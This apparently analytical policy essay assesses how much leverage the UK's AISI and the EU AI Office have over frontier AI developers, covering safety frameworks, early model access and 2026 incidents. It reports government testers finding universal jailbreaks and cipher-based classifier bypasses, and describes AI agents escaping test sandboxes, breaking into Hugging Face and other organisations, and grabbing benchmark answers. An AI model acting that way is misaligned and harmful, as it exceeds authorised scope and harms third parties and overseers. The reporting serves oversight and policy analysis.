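The signatures are good evidence that the law can get companies to make commitments. Google signed the code despite having openly criticised it, which is hard to imagine without the AI Act behind the code. Companies signed memorandums with AISI without any such law, but those are general, while the code commits the same companies to deadlines counted in days.

Still, signing was a fairly small commitment. The duties applied either way, the first year was lenient, and a company could leave whenever it liked. Companies were mostly choosing between two ways of showing compliance, and the code was the easier one.

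The signatures are weak evidence that companies behave differently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the code's measures with the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic's version dates from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, both before the final code. Meta issued its version four days after the code came out and then refused to sign. So leading developers wrote frameworks whether or not they signed, and Küsters' worry that the code would mostly approve existing practice looks at least partly right.

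Companies could have adapted their safety frameworks to the code after its first draft came out in November 2024. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published the first versions of their frameworks in 2023, before drafting began.

On 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could impose fines, OpenAI publicly described how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The timing suggests that the Commission's coming powers had some effect. But a company can line up its existing work with a code without changing any of it, and OpenAI had already failed to file the incident report that the Act required in May.

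The code is more likely to change companies' behaviour where it requires things they had little reason to do before, such as providing unredacted model reports, forecasting when their models will reach the next risk tier and reporting incidents within days. The AI Office receives this information in confidence. Signatories must also state in each model report whether outside input informed the decision to go ahead. If a finding by AISI led a signatory to delay a model or restrict access to it, the company should have told the AI Office, which may therefore know more than the British public does about AISI's influence.

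## What developers' own documents say has changed

The model reports that signatories send to the AI Office are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on what developers choose to publish, mainly system cards, safety frameworks and blog posts. These documents leave out changes made privately, and they are better evidence of a company's stated reasons for a change than of its real ones. A company might, for example, avoid mentioning the Commission so that it doesn't appear to have given in.

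A developer's general praise for AISI deserves little trust, because companies benefit from saying that they work closely with governments. A statement that a government tester got past the company's protections within hours deserves more, because the company gains much less by telling customers this.

### Repairs that developers credit to AISI

OpenAI has described changes it made after AISI tested its safeguards against biological misuse. AISI's staff attacked those safeguards from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI, AISI sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's engineers fixed parts of the product, corrected how the company enforced its policies, and further trained some of its classifiers, the smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous content. Some of the faults were in the product's settings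 and had let harmful material in or out without alerting the moderation system.

The two teams met about once a week. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and AISI attacked them again. According to OpenAI, AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. An attack that worked on many kinds of request now required sophisticated techniques, and anyone developing one would have set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have banned them.

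OpenAI's separate testing campaigns took more than 5,000 hours and may have found some of the same faults. But AISI had unusual access, since it could read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI says this let AISI find failures that malicious users would have struggled to find. This access makes it more likely that the repairs depended on AISI, but less clear that they stopped any real attacks.

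The same account credits AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, with a quicker result. CAISI combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent with a trick for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. It would surely have done so whoever had reported them, which suggests that finding a serious enough flaw can get it fixed without any legal power.

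The law firm Burges Salmon summarises a similar account from Anthropic. AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. One weakness they found was that users could get harmful requests past the classifiers by writing them in cipher. Anthropic improved its filters and also changed the design of the system, which usually takes more work. Because both institutes tested the same classifiers, the account doesn't show what Anthropic would have changed if only AISI had tested them.

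The companies and the British government say roughly the same thing. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites DSIT's annual accounts for the claim that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. OpenAI's dozen or more vulnerabilities could be a good part of that total. The agreement only mildly supports these claims, since both sides want voluntary testing to look useful. Press coverage adds little, because articles such as CyberScoop's on the 2025 work largely repeat what the companies said.

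In 2026 AISI turned to safeguards against hacking and found a single way around GPT-5.5's that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. The Decoder reports that OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026), which is franker than most, reports that in every round of tests AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain. These are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. AISI often needed only hours to find them, and some let the model carry out long hacking tasks with its abilities apparently intact. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and block the particular jailbreaks AISI reported. It also says AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

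The card is fairly good evidence that OpenAI would have missed some of these faults without AISI. OpenAI's own automated search for jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of processor time. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after OpenAI added protections. AISI still got past the safeguards in every round of its testing. AISI did have some advantages. It could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and got live feedback from the classifiers, and some of its rounds may have come before OpenAI finished its own work. Four private testing firms had similar access from early June, and OpenAI says that before the launch it dealt with everything they found.

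OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to AISI's reports, but it released GPT-5.6 while AISI still expected to find more faults of the same kind.

AISI is less visible in OpenAI's next big release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the company's new internal controls to its own Preparedness Framework and to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. The card's section on jailbreak testing lists four private firms and SecureBio, which is also building tests for the AI Office, but it does not list AISI. AISI may not have tested those safeguards, or OpenAI may have reported AISI's tests elsewhere.

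OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra names neither AISI nor any law. It says that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation that AISI published later that month, however, Astra attacked forbidden targets far more often than Sol. OpenAI and AISI ran different tests, so both results can be right, but a customer who read only the overview would have thought the problem was shrinking.

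### Frameworks written for California and Brussels

The influence of laws is easier to trace in companies' documents than that of testers, because companies usually say when they publish something to comply with a law. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that on 19 December Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Its plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and the company's response to safety incidents.

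Anthropic had supported the law and may have been happy to write the document, but it describes publication as one of the law's key requirements. The timing also suggests that the law prompted publication, and no other explanation fits as well. Neither AISI nor the AI Office has an equally clear example of influencing a developer's documents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's Act and the public summary of the safety framework that the EU code requires. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May 2026 and said that the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new document's stated purpose is to "document our current technical and organizational processes". OpenAI therefore claims that the laws made it explain its processes, but does not claim that either law made it safer.

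Some parts of the framework can still be traced to the EU, because OpenAI ties them to the AI Act or the code by name. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI promises to update its model report if it has good reason to think its case for releasing a model no longer holds, and to check at least every six months whether its most capable models need an update. If the yearly review finds it has fallen short of the code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the shortfall.

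Other parts of the framework come from California's Act. The framework defines a systemic risk partly as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, which closely follows the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A passage on models whose actions would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them also closely follows the Act. The EU code doesn't define risk by a number of deaths in this way. OpenAI seems to have combined the two laws, using the more exact definition where it could.

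The clearest addition is a section on harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in an election. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, as the GPT-5.6 card applies it, rates models for biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks, including manipulation, so it is the most likely reason for the new section.

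The manipulation section is also the emptiest in the framework. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It publishes none for manipulation, though the code requires tiers for all four risks, and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that watching for influence campaigns after release works better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, because a persuasive paragraph looks much the same whether it comes from a charity or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version in confidence. If it hasn't, the Office has good reason to ask why the manipulation tiers are missing.

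The framework is similarly loose about outside testers. The code requires them, with exceptions, while OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from outside experts. OpenAI names the US government and the European Commission among the bodies whose feedback it uses where appropriate. It does not name AISI, but implicitly includes it among "other government agencies".

The six-month check may also matter less than it sounds. OpenAI won't update a report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is at least about as safe as an older one. GPT-5.6 came out in July 2026 and the more capable Astra in September. GPT-5.6 will no longer be among the company's most capable models by January 2027, when its check would fall due. A developer that releases models this fast might seldom have to do a six-month update.

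The timing suggests that Brussels deserves a little credit for OpenAI's framework. MLex's *Anthropic to sign EU AI Act's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed to signing the code by July 2025. OpenAI published the framework ten months later, almost five months after California's law took effect and nine weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The date fits the European deadline better, though OpenAI may have given the AI Office an earlier version or met California's deadline in some other way.

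METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has published an example of what a developer's framework might look like. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) draws mainly on the code's safety chapter, and secondarily on California's Act and on what companies' existing policies have in common. A company that followed it would produce a document with the code's headings, including one on a healthy risk culture, whichever law it was trying to satisfy. METR doesn't consider the example state of the art.

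The table sets out the changes that OpenAI and Anthropic have explained publicly.

| Company | Date | What changed | Outside tester credited | Law or event named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Product settings, policy enforcement and classifiers | AISI | – |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | – |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | New public framework | – | California's Act and the EU code |
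| OpenAI | July 2026 | Protection against particular jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | AISI | – |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Stricter isolation and monitoring of Astra | – | The Hugging Face incident |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | Design and filters of its classifiers | AISI and CAISI | – |
| Anthropic | December 2025 | New public framework | – | California's Act |

Developers attribute changes in their products to testers and changes in their paperwork to laws. This is partly because system cards describe tests and compliance frameworks cite laws, but it also fits how the two bodies work. AISI finds a particular fault, which the company can fix that week. The EU code calls for procedures, and their effect on a model would be hard to see from outside even if it were large.

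### What comparisons with the code can show

Two studies from 2025 compared companies' documents with the code. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched what companies were doing to the measures in the safety chapter. The study appeared in July 2025, the month the final code came out, so it is most useful as a baseline. If a company already met a measure then, the signed code can't have caused it, though the earlier drafts might have. The Future of Life Institute published its comparison of frameworks in November.

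A match between a framework and the code doesn't show which came first. The drafters consulted the developers closely, so they may have taken a measure from a company's existing policy. Anthropic says it has long championed the code's values, which suggests that signing changed little for the company.

The dates of the companies' frameworks are weak evidence that the code prompted them. The institute dates xAI's framework to 20 August 2025 and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's to 22 September. Both came out within eleven weeks of the final code, after the companies had signed at least part of it. But Meta, which refused to sign, also updated its framework that summer. The institute lists no frameworks for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which haven't signed either.

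Comparing the documents' wording would be a better test. The code would be the likely cause of a change if a signatory's new version contained something that the code requires, that the company had never done before, and that Meta's version lacked. OpenAI's section on manipulation roughly meets the first two conditions, but it contains very little.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

The strongest evidence against both bodies' influence is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, removed the promise when it took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

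Anthropic weakened the most demanding of its own rules about seven months after signing the whole EU code, while AISI was regularly testing its models. Neither relationship prevented this, though both bodies would count Anthropic among their more cooperative partners. A change to a company's own rules ranks above a repair on the scale of leverage.

In partial defence of the AI Office, it couldn't fine anyone in February 2026 and had promised to treat signatories leniently until August. The case therefore shows what effect a signature had without enforcement, and is weaker evidence of the effect it has now.

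The change may also matter less in the EU than it appears to. The code requires a signatory to judge a model's risks acceptable before going ahead, with no exception for a company whose competitors are catching up. Anthropic could drop the promise from its own policy and still have a similar obligation to the AI Office for any model it sells in the EU. But the company itself decides what counts as acceptable, so a less cautious policy could lead to a less cautious judgement without breaking the code.

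Changes are harder to follow when a company keeps its own policy separate from its compliance documents. Anthropic published its framework for California two months before it rewrote its scaling policy, and OpenAI also has two frameworks. A company can loosen its own policy without changing the document a regulator reads, or do the reverse, so an outsider who reads only one may get the wrong idea of what has changed.

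AISI has no comparable defence, but it was never responsible for holding companies to their promises. It could raise the matter with ministers, and a British law might have made the pledge binding. Anthropic reportedly cited competitors as its reason, and AISI can't do much about those. A rule that binds every company in a market would address that concern directly, and of the two bodies only the AI Office enforces one.

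Policies are also an imperfect guide to conduct. Nine months after dropping the pledge in February 2026, Anthropic delayed the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks. Some companies may keep a promise on paper and never act on it. Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge is therefore better evidence of what it was willing to commit to than of what it would do.

### Other pressures on the companies

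OpenAI made its most far-reaching changes of 2026 after its own accident, the Hugging Face incident. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says the company has had stronger safeguards and alignment requirements since the incident. OpenAI now believes that frontier models should train without live access to the internet. It monitors all internal use in which a model can operate tools, and it requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

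The order of events suggests that the AI Office was not the original cause. The incident happened in July, before the Commission had enforcement powers, and the first requests for information went out in late August. The prospect of those powers may still have made OpenAI act faster or more thoroughly. AISI played a small, unintended part. In August, OpenAI promised to set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents in outside cyber tests, and said that one of the incidents it discussed had happened in a test AISI was running.

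Companies also cite American politics as a cause. In November OpenAI agreed to let four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safety work from the inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that this supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed with the US government in September. The announcement followed a lawsuit from California, whose attorney general said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

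Observers disagree about how much pressure OpenAI was under. ITPro concludes that politics forced its hand. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks nobody was forcing the company to act. He points out that chief executive Sam Altman had already pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and argues that the November agreements fall short of that. If he is right, Anthropic's announcement did more than any government to start the process, and the Accord then gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

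Customers probably matter as well, though companies rarely say so in safety documents. OpenAI's governance framework cites security certificates such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2, which large firms often ask for before they buy software. OpenAI would want those even without the EU's rules on protecting models from theft. Insurers might make similar demands, and a company planning to sell shares to the public has reason to show investors that its models are under control, though neither motive is likely to appear in a system card. Customers, insurers and investors would all push a company in much the same direction as AISI or the AI Office, so no single one of them should get much of the credit for general improvements in security.

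*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of companies' safety claims as one of ten gaps in the rules for AI. OpenAI's new assessors might fill a little of this gap. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and readers would then learn more than they do now when a company stays silent.

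## Who was given access to new models, and when

OpenAI chose the four organisations that can now examine its models from the inside, and for most of the time since 2023 developers have also chosen which governments see new models early. Access is the weakest sign of leverage, but its dates are easier to check than a company's reasons for changing a product, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of AISI and the AI Office.

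### The Bletchley promises

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models before and after release. The agreement was not legally binding and did not specify how long before release testers would get a model or how much of it they could see.

Developers were slow to give AISI early access to their models. In April 2024 Politico reported that AISI was still not getting most of the leading models before release. The next month AISI published its first results, which covered five models that the public could already use, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. AISI had just over 30 staff in London at the time and may have started with the models that were easiest to get. It also announced an office in San Francisco, partly to be closer to Anthropic and OpenAI.

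Access improved in late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released.

The British government doesn't publish a list of the models AISI has been given access to. In January 2026 a written parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3 and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their newest models. Narayan, the minister, replied that the government does not give a running commentary on such tests. AISI had tested more than 30 models by spring 2026, so any public timeline leaves out many of them.

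### The timeline

A dash marks access that is not on the public record.

| Model | Release | AISI's access | EU access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | Before release | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | Before release | – |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | From May 2025, to test safeguards | – |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | Before release | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, selected partners | In April, with results six days after the announcement | – |
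| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026; offline 12 June to 1 July | In the weeks before release | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026, selected partners | By July 2026 | ENISA, by 10 September 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June 2026 for selected partners, July for the public | Before public release | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026, selected partners | Not before release; later access unknown | ENISA had none on 10 September |
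| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September 2026 | Before release | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | Reportedly held back for US review; later access unknown | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Announced 30 September 2026 | By 12 October 2026 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | Before release | – |

The table has no date for the AI Office. ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, is the only EU body known to have tested one of these models under a special arrangement, and it does not enforce the AI Act.

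The dashes show only that the Commission had no early access that it wanted to advertise, whereas British ministers often mention AISI's. A developer may have given the AI Office private access that neither side has announced. The Office also had no power to demand a model until August 2026.

Developers had released all the models in the first eight rows before the Office could demand access to a model, so only the last five rows are evidence of what the law can do.

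### Mythos in April

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company shared it with vetted organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers could use them. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and security experts widely cited AISI's findings.

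Anthropic was not obliged to give AISI access. It could have chosen an agency from any allied country, or none. It most likely chose AISI because its staff had simulated networks ready to test the model on and could say something useful about it within days. AISI had also been testing Anthropic's models since at least 2024, and that familiarity probably helped.

The Commission had to lobby for access to Anthropic's Mythos model because it could not yet require it. According to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, Anthropic proposed in late May to let ENISA use the model, and the two sides then argued for months over the type and scope of that access. In June, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that access to models would become mandatory "where necessary" once the AI Office's powers began in August,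 as Pisonero Hernández reported.

### The American order

By then the US government had started to control who saw new models. Its testing body had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that under the order American officials see a model before any other "trusted partner" does, and that the threshold for which models the order covers is classified.

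Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5, its new public model, and the more powerful Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic described the method as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which it said other public models would do without a workaround. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable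 AI restrictions*. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government gave Anthropic its evidence only orally.

Anthropic also said that AISI, the US government and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a method that worked broadly. Despite AISI's testing, a single American letter caused every customer to lose access within hours. That is a larger change than any AISI or the AI Office has publicly brought about.

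*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco, kept Mythos Preview after the order, while ENISA lost its access. It isn't clear that ENISA had ever used the model. Chatham House says in *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) that the EU lost access days after Anthropic offered it, but Bloomberg describes only an offer.

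The Commission could do little except object. Its spokesman, Regnier, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. The US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June and lifted the directive on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

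In the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request, and its chief executive told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that companies would need government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary, though after June a company might reasonably doubt how voluntary it was.

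At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier information from the US government before it imposed any more restrictions like those on Mythos, according to the head of South Korea's institute (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*).

### What the EU got in September

On 10 September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, about five months after AISI published its results on a different model, Mythos Preview. The gap for Mythos 5 was probably shorter. AISI had Mythos 5 by July, more than five weeks before the Commission's announcement, according to its published analysis of why the model misbehaved in an AISI test that month.

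The AI Act may have helped ENISA get access, which came 39 days after the Office's powers began. Anthropic knew by then that the Commission could make a formal demand. But the Commission attributed the result to "constructive engagement", and the American restrictions had delayed the talks for reasons unrelated to EU law. ENISA may also have been given access to find flaws in European systems rather than to judge whether Anthropic complies with the Act, but the Commission has not stated the purpose.

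Anthropic had meanwhile released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. On 6 October an EU official admitted anonymously to AFP that the access problem could recur (The New Indian Express). In one sense it already had, since ENISA had been one version behind since the day it got access. By early December there was no public sign that ENISA had received the newer version, or that the Commission had faced another dispute like the one in June.

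### Britain's interruption

AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release either. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. AISI's director, de Zoete, told a committee of MPs that Anthropic had been clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. That only partly explains the decision. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that American officials had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations for a time, and AISI could still test it.

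A fuller explanation came two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, and a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September (ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes a senior American official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

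Only weeks earlier, AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That is consistent with a rule giving Washington first access if American testers had finished with Astra first. Such a rule would prevent AISI from testing a model before release only when the developer left too little time before launch.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was "now" evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed its position after he lobbied it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. The interruption seems to have been partial. It certainly affected Mythos 5.1 and probably affected the models of 22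 September, and it lasted about six weeks at most if the October announcement ended it for all of them.

AISI's access may not have fully resumed. The only model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, is Google's, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's case is fairly clear, since the company says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn. There is no similar evidence for Anthropic's newest models. AISI says it will run its hardest hacking test on other companies' models (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)), and a result for an Anthropic model would show that access had resumed. Narayan was cautious, saying that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

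### Products that reached the EU late

Developers have also chosen to keep products out of the EU, though the best-known cases predate the AI Office's powers. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Its complaint was mainly about data protection law and the use of Europeans' posts for training, not the AI Act. That autumn, the licence for Llama 3.2 denied EU companies the right to use the model's multimodal versions.

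Apple said in June 2024 that it would withhold its Apple Intelligence features from EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open up to rivals. The features reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025. OpenAI launched its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 but did not offer it in the EU, Britain or Switzerland until the end of February 2025, and gave little public explanation for the delay.

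Sora was delayed in Britain as well as the EU, although Britain had no AI Act and had only inherited the EU's data protection rules. The AI Act therefore can't be the whole reason, and neither Meta nor Apple named it as their main one. OpenAI, Meta and Apple may all have overstated the burden of the rules, since each would gain if the EU relaxed them.

These delays weaken the AI Office in one way, because the power to order a product off the market is less of a threat to a company willing to stay away for a few months. But the companies came back, or in Meta's case kept selling other products in the EU, which suggests that the market is too valuable to abandon for long.

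### Skill, law and Washington

AISI's record before September 2026 is good evidence that expertise can win early access without any law. Developers repeatedly showed it new models, including one that they showed to no other foreign government. The record is weaker evidence that expertise can keep that access. AISI's staff were as skilled on 1 September as in August, but they still lost access to a model. If the Telegraph is right, a minister had to lobby to get the American policy changed.

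The EU's law has not had a comparable test. The Commission has not announced a formal demand for access to any model, and Mythos 5.1 would be a difficult first case. If Anthropic offers it only to American organisations, Anthropic may never have placed it on the EU market, and the AI Act might not apply. The Commission would have a stronger case for demanding access to Fable 5.1, the public model that Anthropic released alongside it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different restrictions, according to Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026). If that is also true of the 5.1 versions, the AI Office could demand access to Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, which would be close to Mythos 5.1.

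If the Commission made that demand while an American order forbade Anthropic to comply, the company would risk either a European fine or penalties in its home country. In June it obeyed its home government within hours, while saying publicly that the government was wrong. A threat to take the model off the EU market would not help much, because the American order might already have removed it.

European researchers disagree about how Europe should respond, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment, backed by credible trade threats. Röttger's proposal is closer to what Britain did in October, though Britain used diplomacy instead of threats.

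A fairer test of the law would use a model that Washington has already cleared and that is on sale in both Britain and the EU. If the AI Office formally demanded full access to such a model, researchers could compare the number of days it waited with the weeks or months of access AISI usually gets before public release.

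## How each body acted on the 2026 AI agent incidents

In summer 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got into other people's computer systems. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. AISI and the AI Office had to respond to much the same companies within the same few months. Since August 2026, the AI Office has demanded answers, some of them about these incidents, but it has not publicly demanded access to a model.

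### What the agents did

In July OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into Hugging Face. The Indian Express reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased model that OpenAI has since taken offline, and that they obtained benchmark answers. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* adds that they escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in internal software. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that there were more than 700 agents.

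Anthropic followed on 30 July, reporting that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet and entered the systems of three organisations, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic frena las evaluaciones externas de IA tras incidentes de ciberseguridad*. Its testing partner, the security firm Irregular, had misconfigured an environment meant to be a simulation. The attacks were simple and relied on weaknesses such as poor passwords. OpenAI later described a similar case, also at Irregular, in which GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website while treating it as part of the exercise (Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*).

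Models from Google and Meta also escaped test environments that summer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). AISI had an incident of its own in the last week of July.

### The AI Office's questions

The Commission said little in July, when it could not yet investigate anyone. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said Europe's response "has been silence" and called it an uncomfortable coincidence that the break-in came days before the Commission's powers took effect (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

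OpenAI and Anthropic were in private contact with Brussels. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. It isn't clear whether they handed them over in July or later. On 31 August, a Reuters story still described European regulators as in talks with both companies (CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*).

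The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. That was 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right for the first letters, because Virkkunen confirmed the requests in an interview published on 26 August, though some letters may have gone out later.

The letters were headed "Simple request for information", which could mislead a provider. Mondaq explains that a company may ignore a "simple" request about a finished AI product, although it risks a fine for giving the Office a misleading answer. But a company that ignores a request about a general-purpose model can face the full fine.

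One set of letters, on transparency and copyright, asked how companies comply with EU copyright rules and demanded the training data summaries that some had never published. The other set, on safety and security, asked how companies stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026). Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of, Constantin reports.

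The Office also asked companies what they do about outside evaluators' safety recommendations. AISI is one of the best-known outside evaluators, so an honest answer from OpenAI or Anthropic might list which of AISI's findings the company acted on and which it set aside. The Office may therefore hold better evidence of AISI's leverage than AISI has published.

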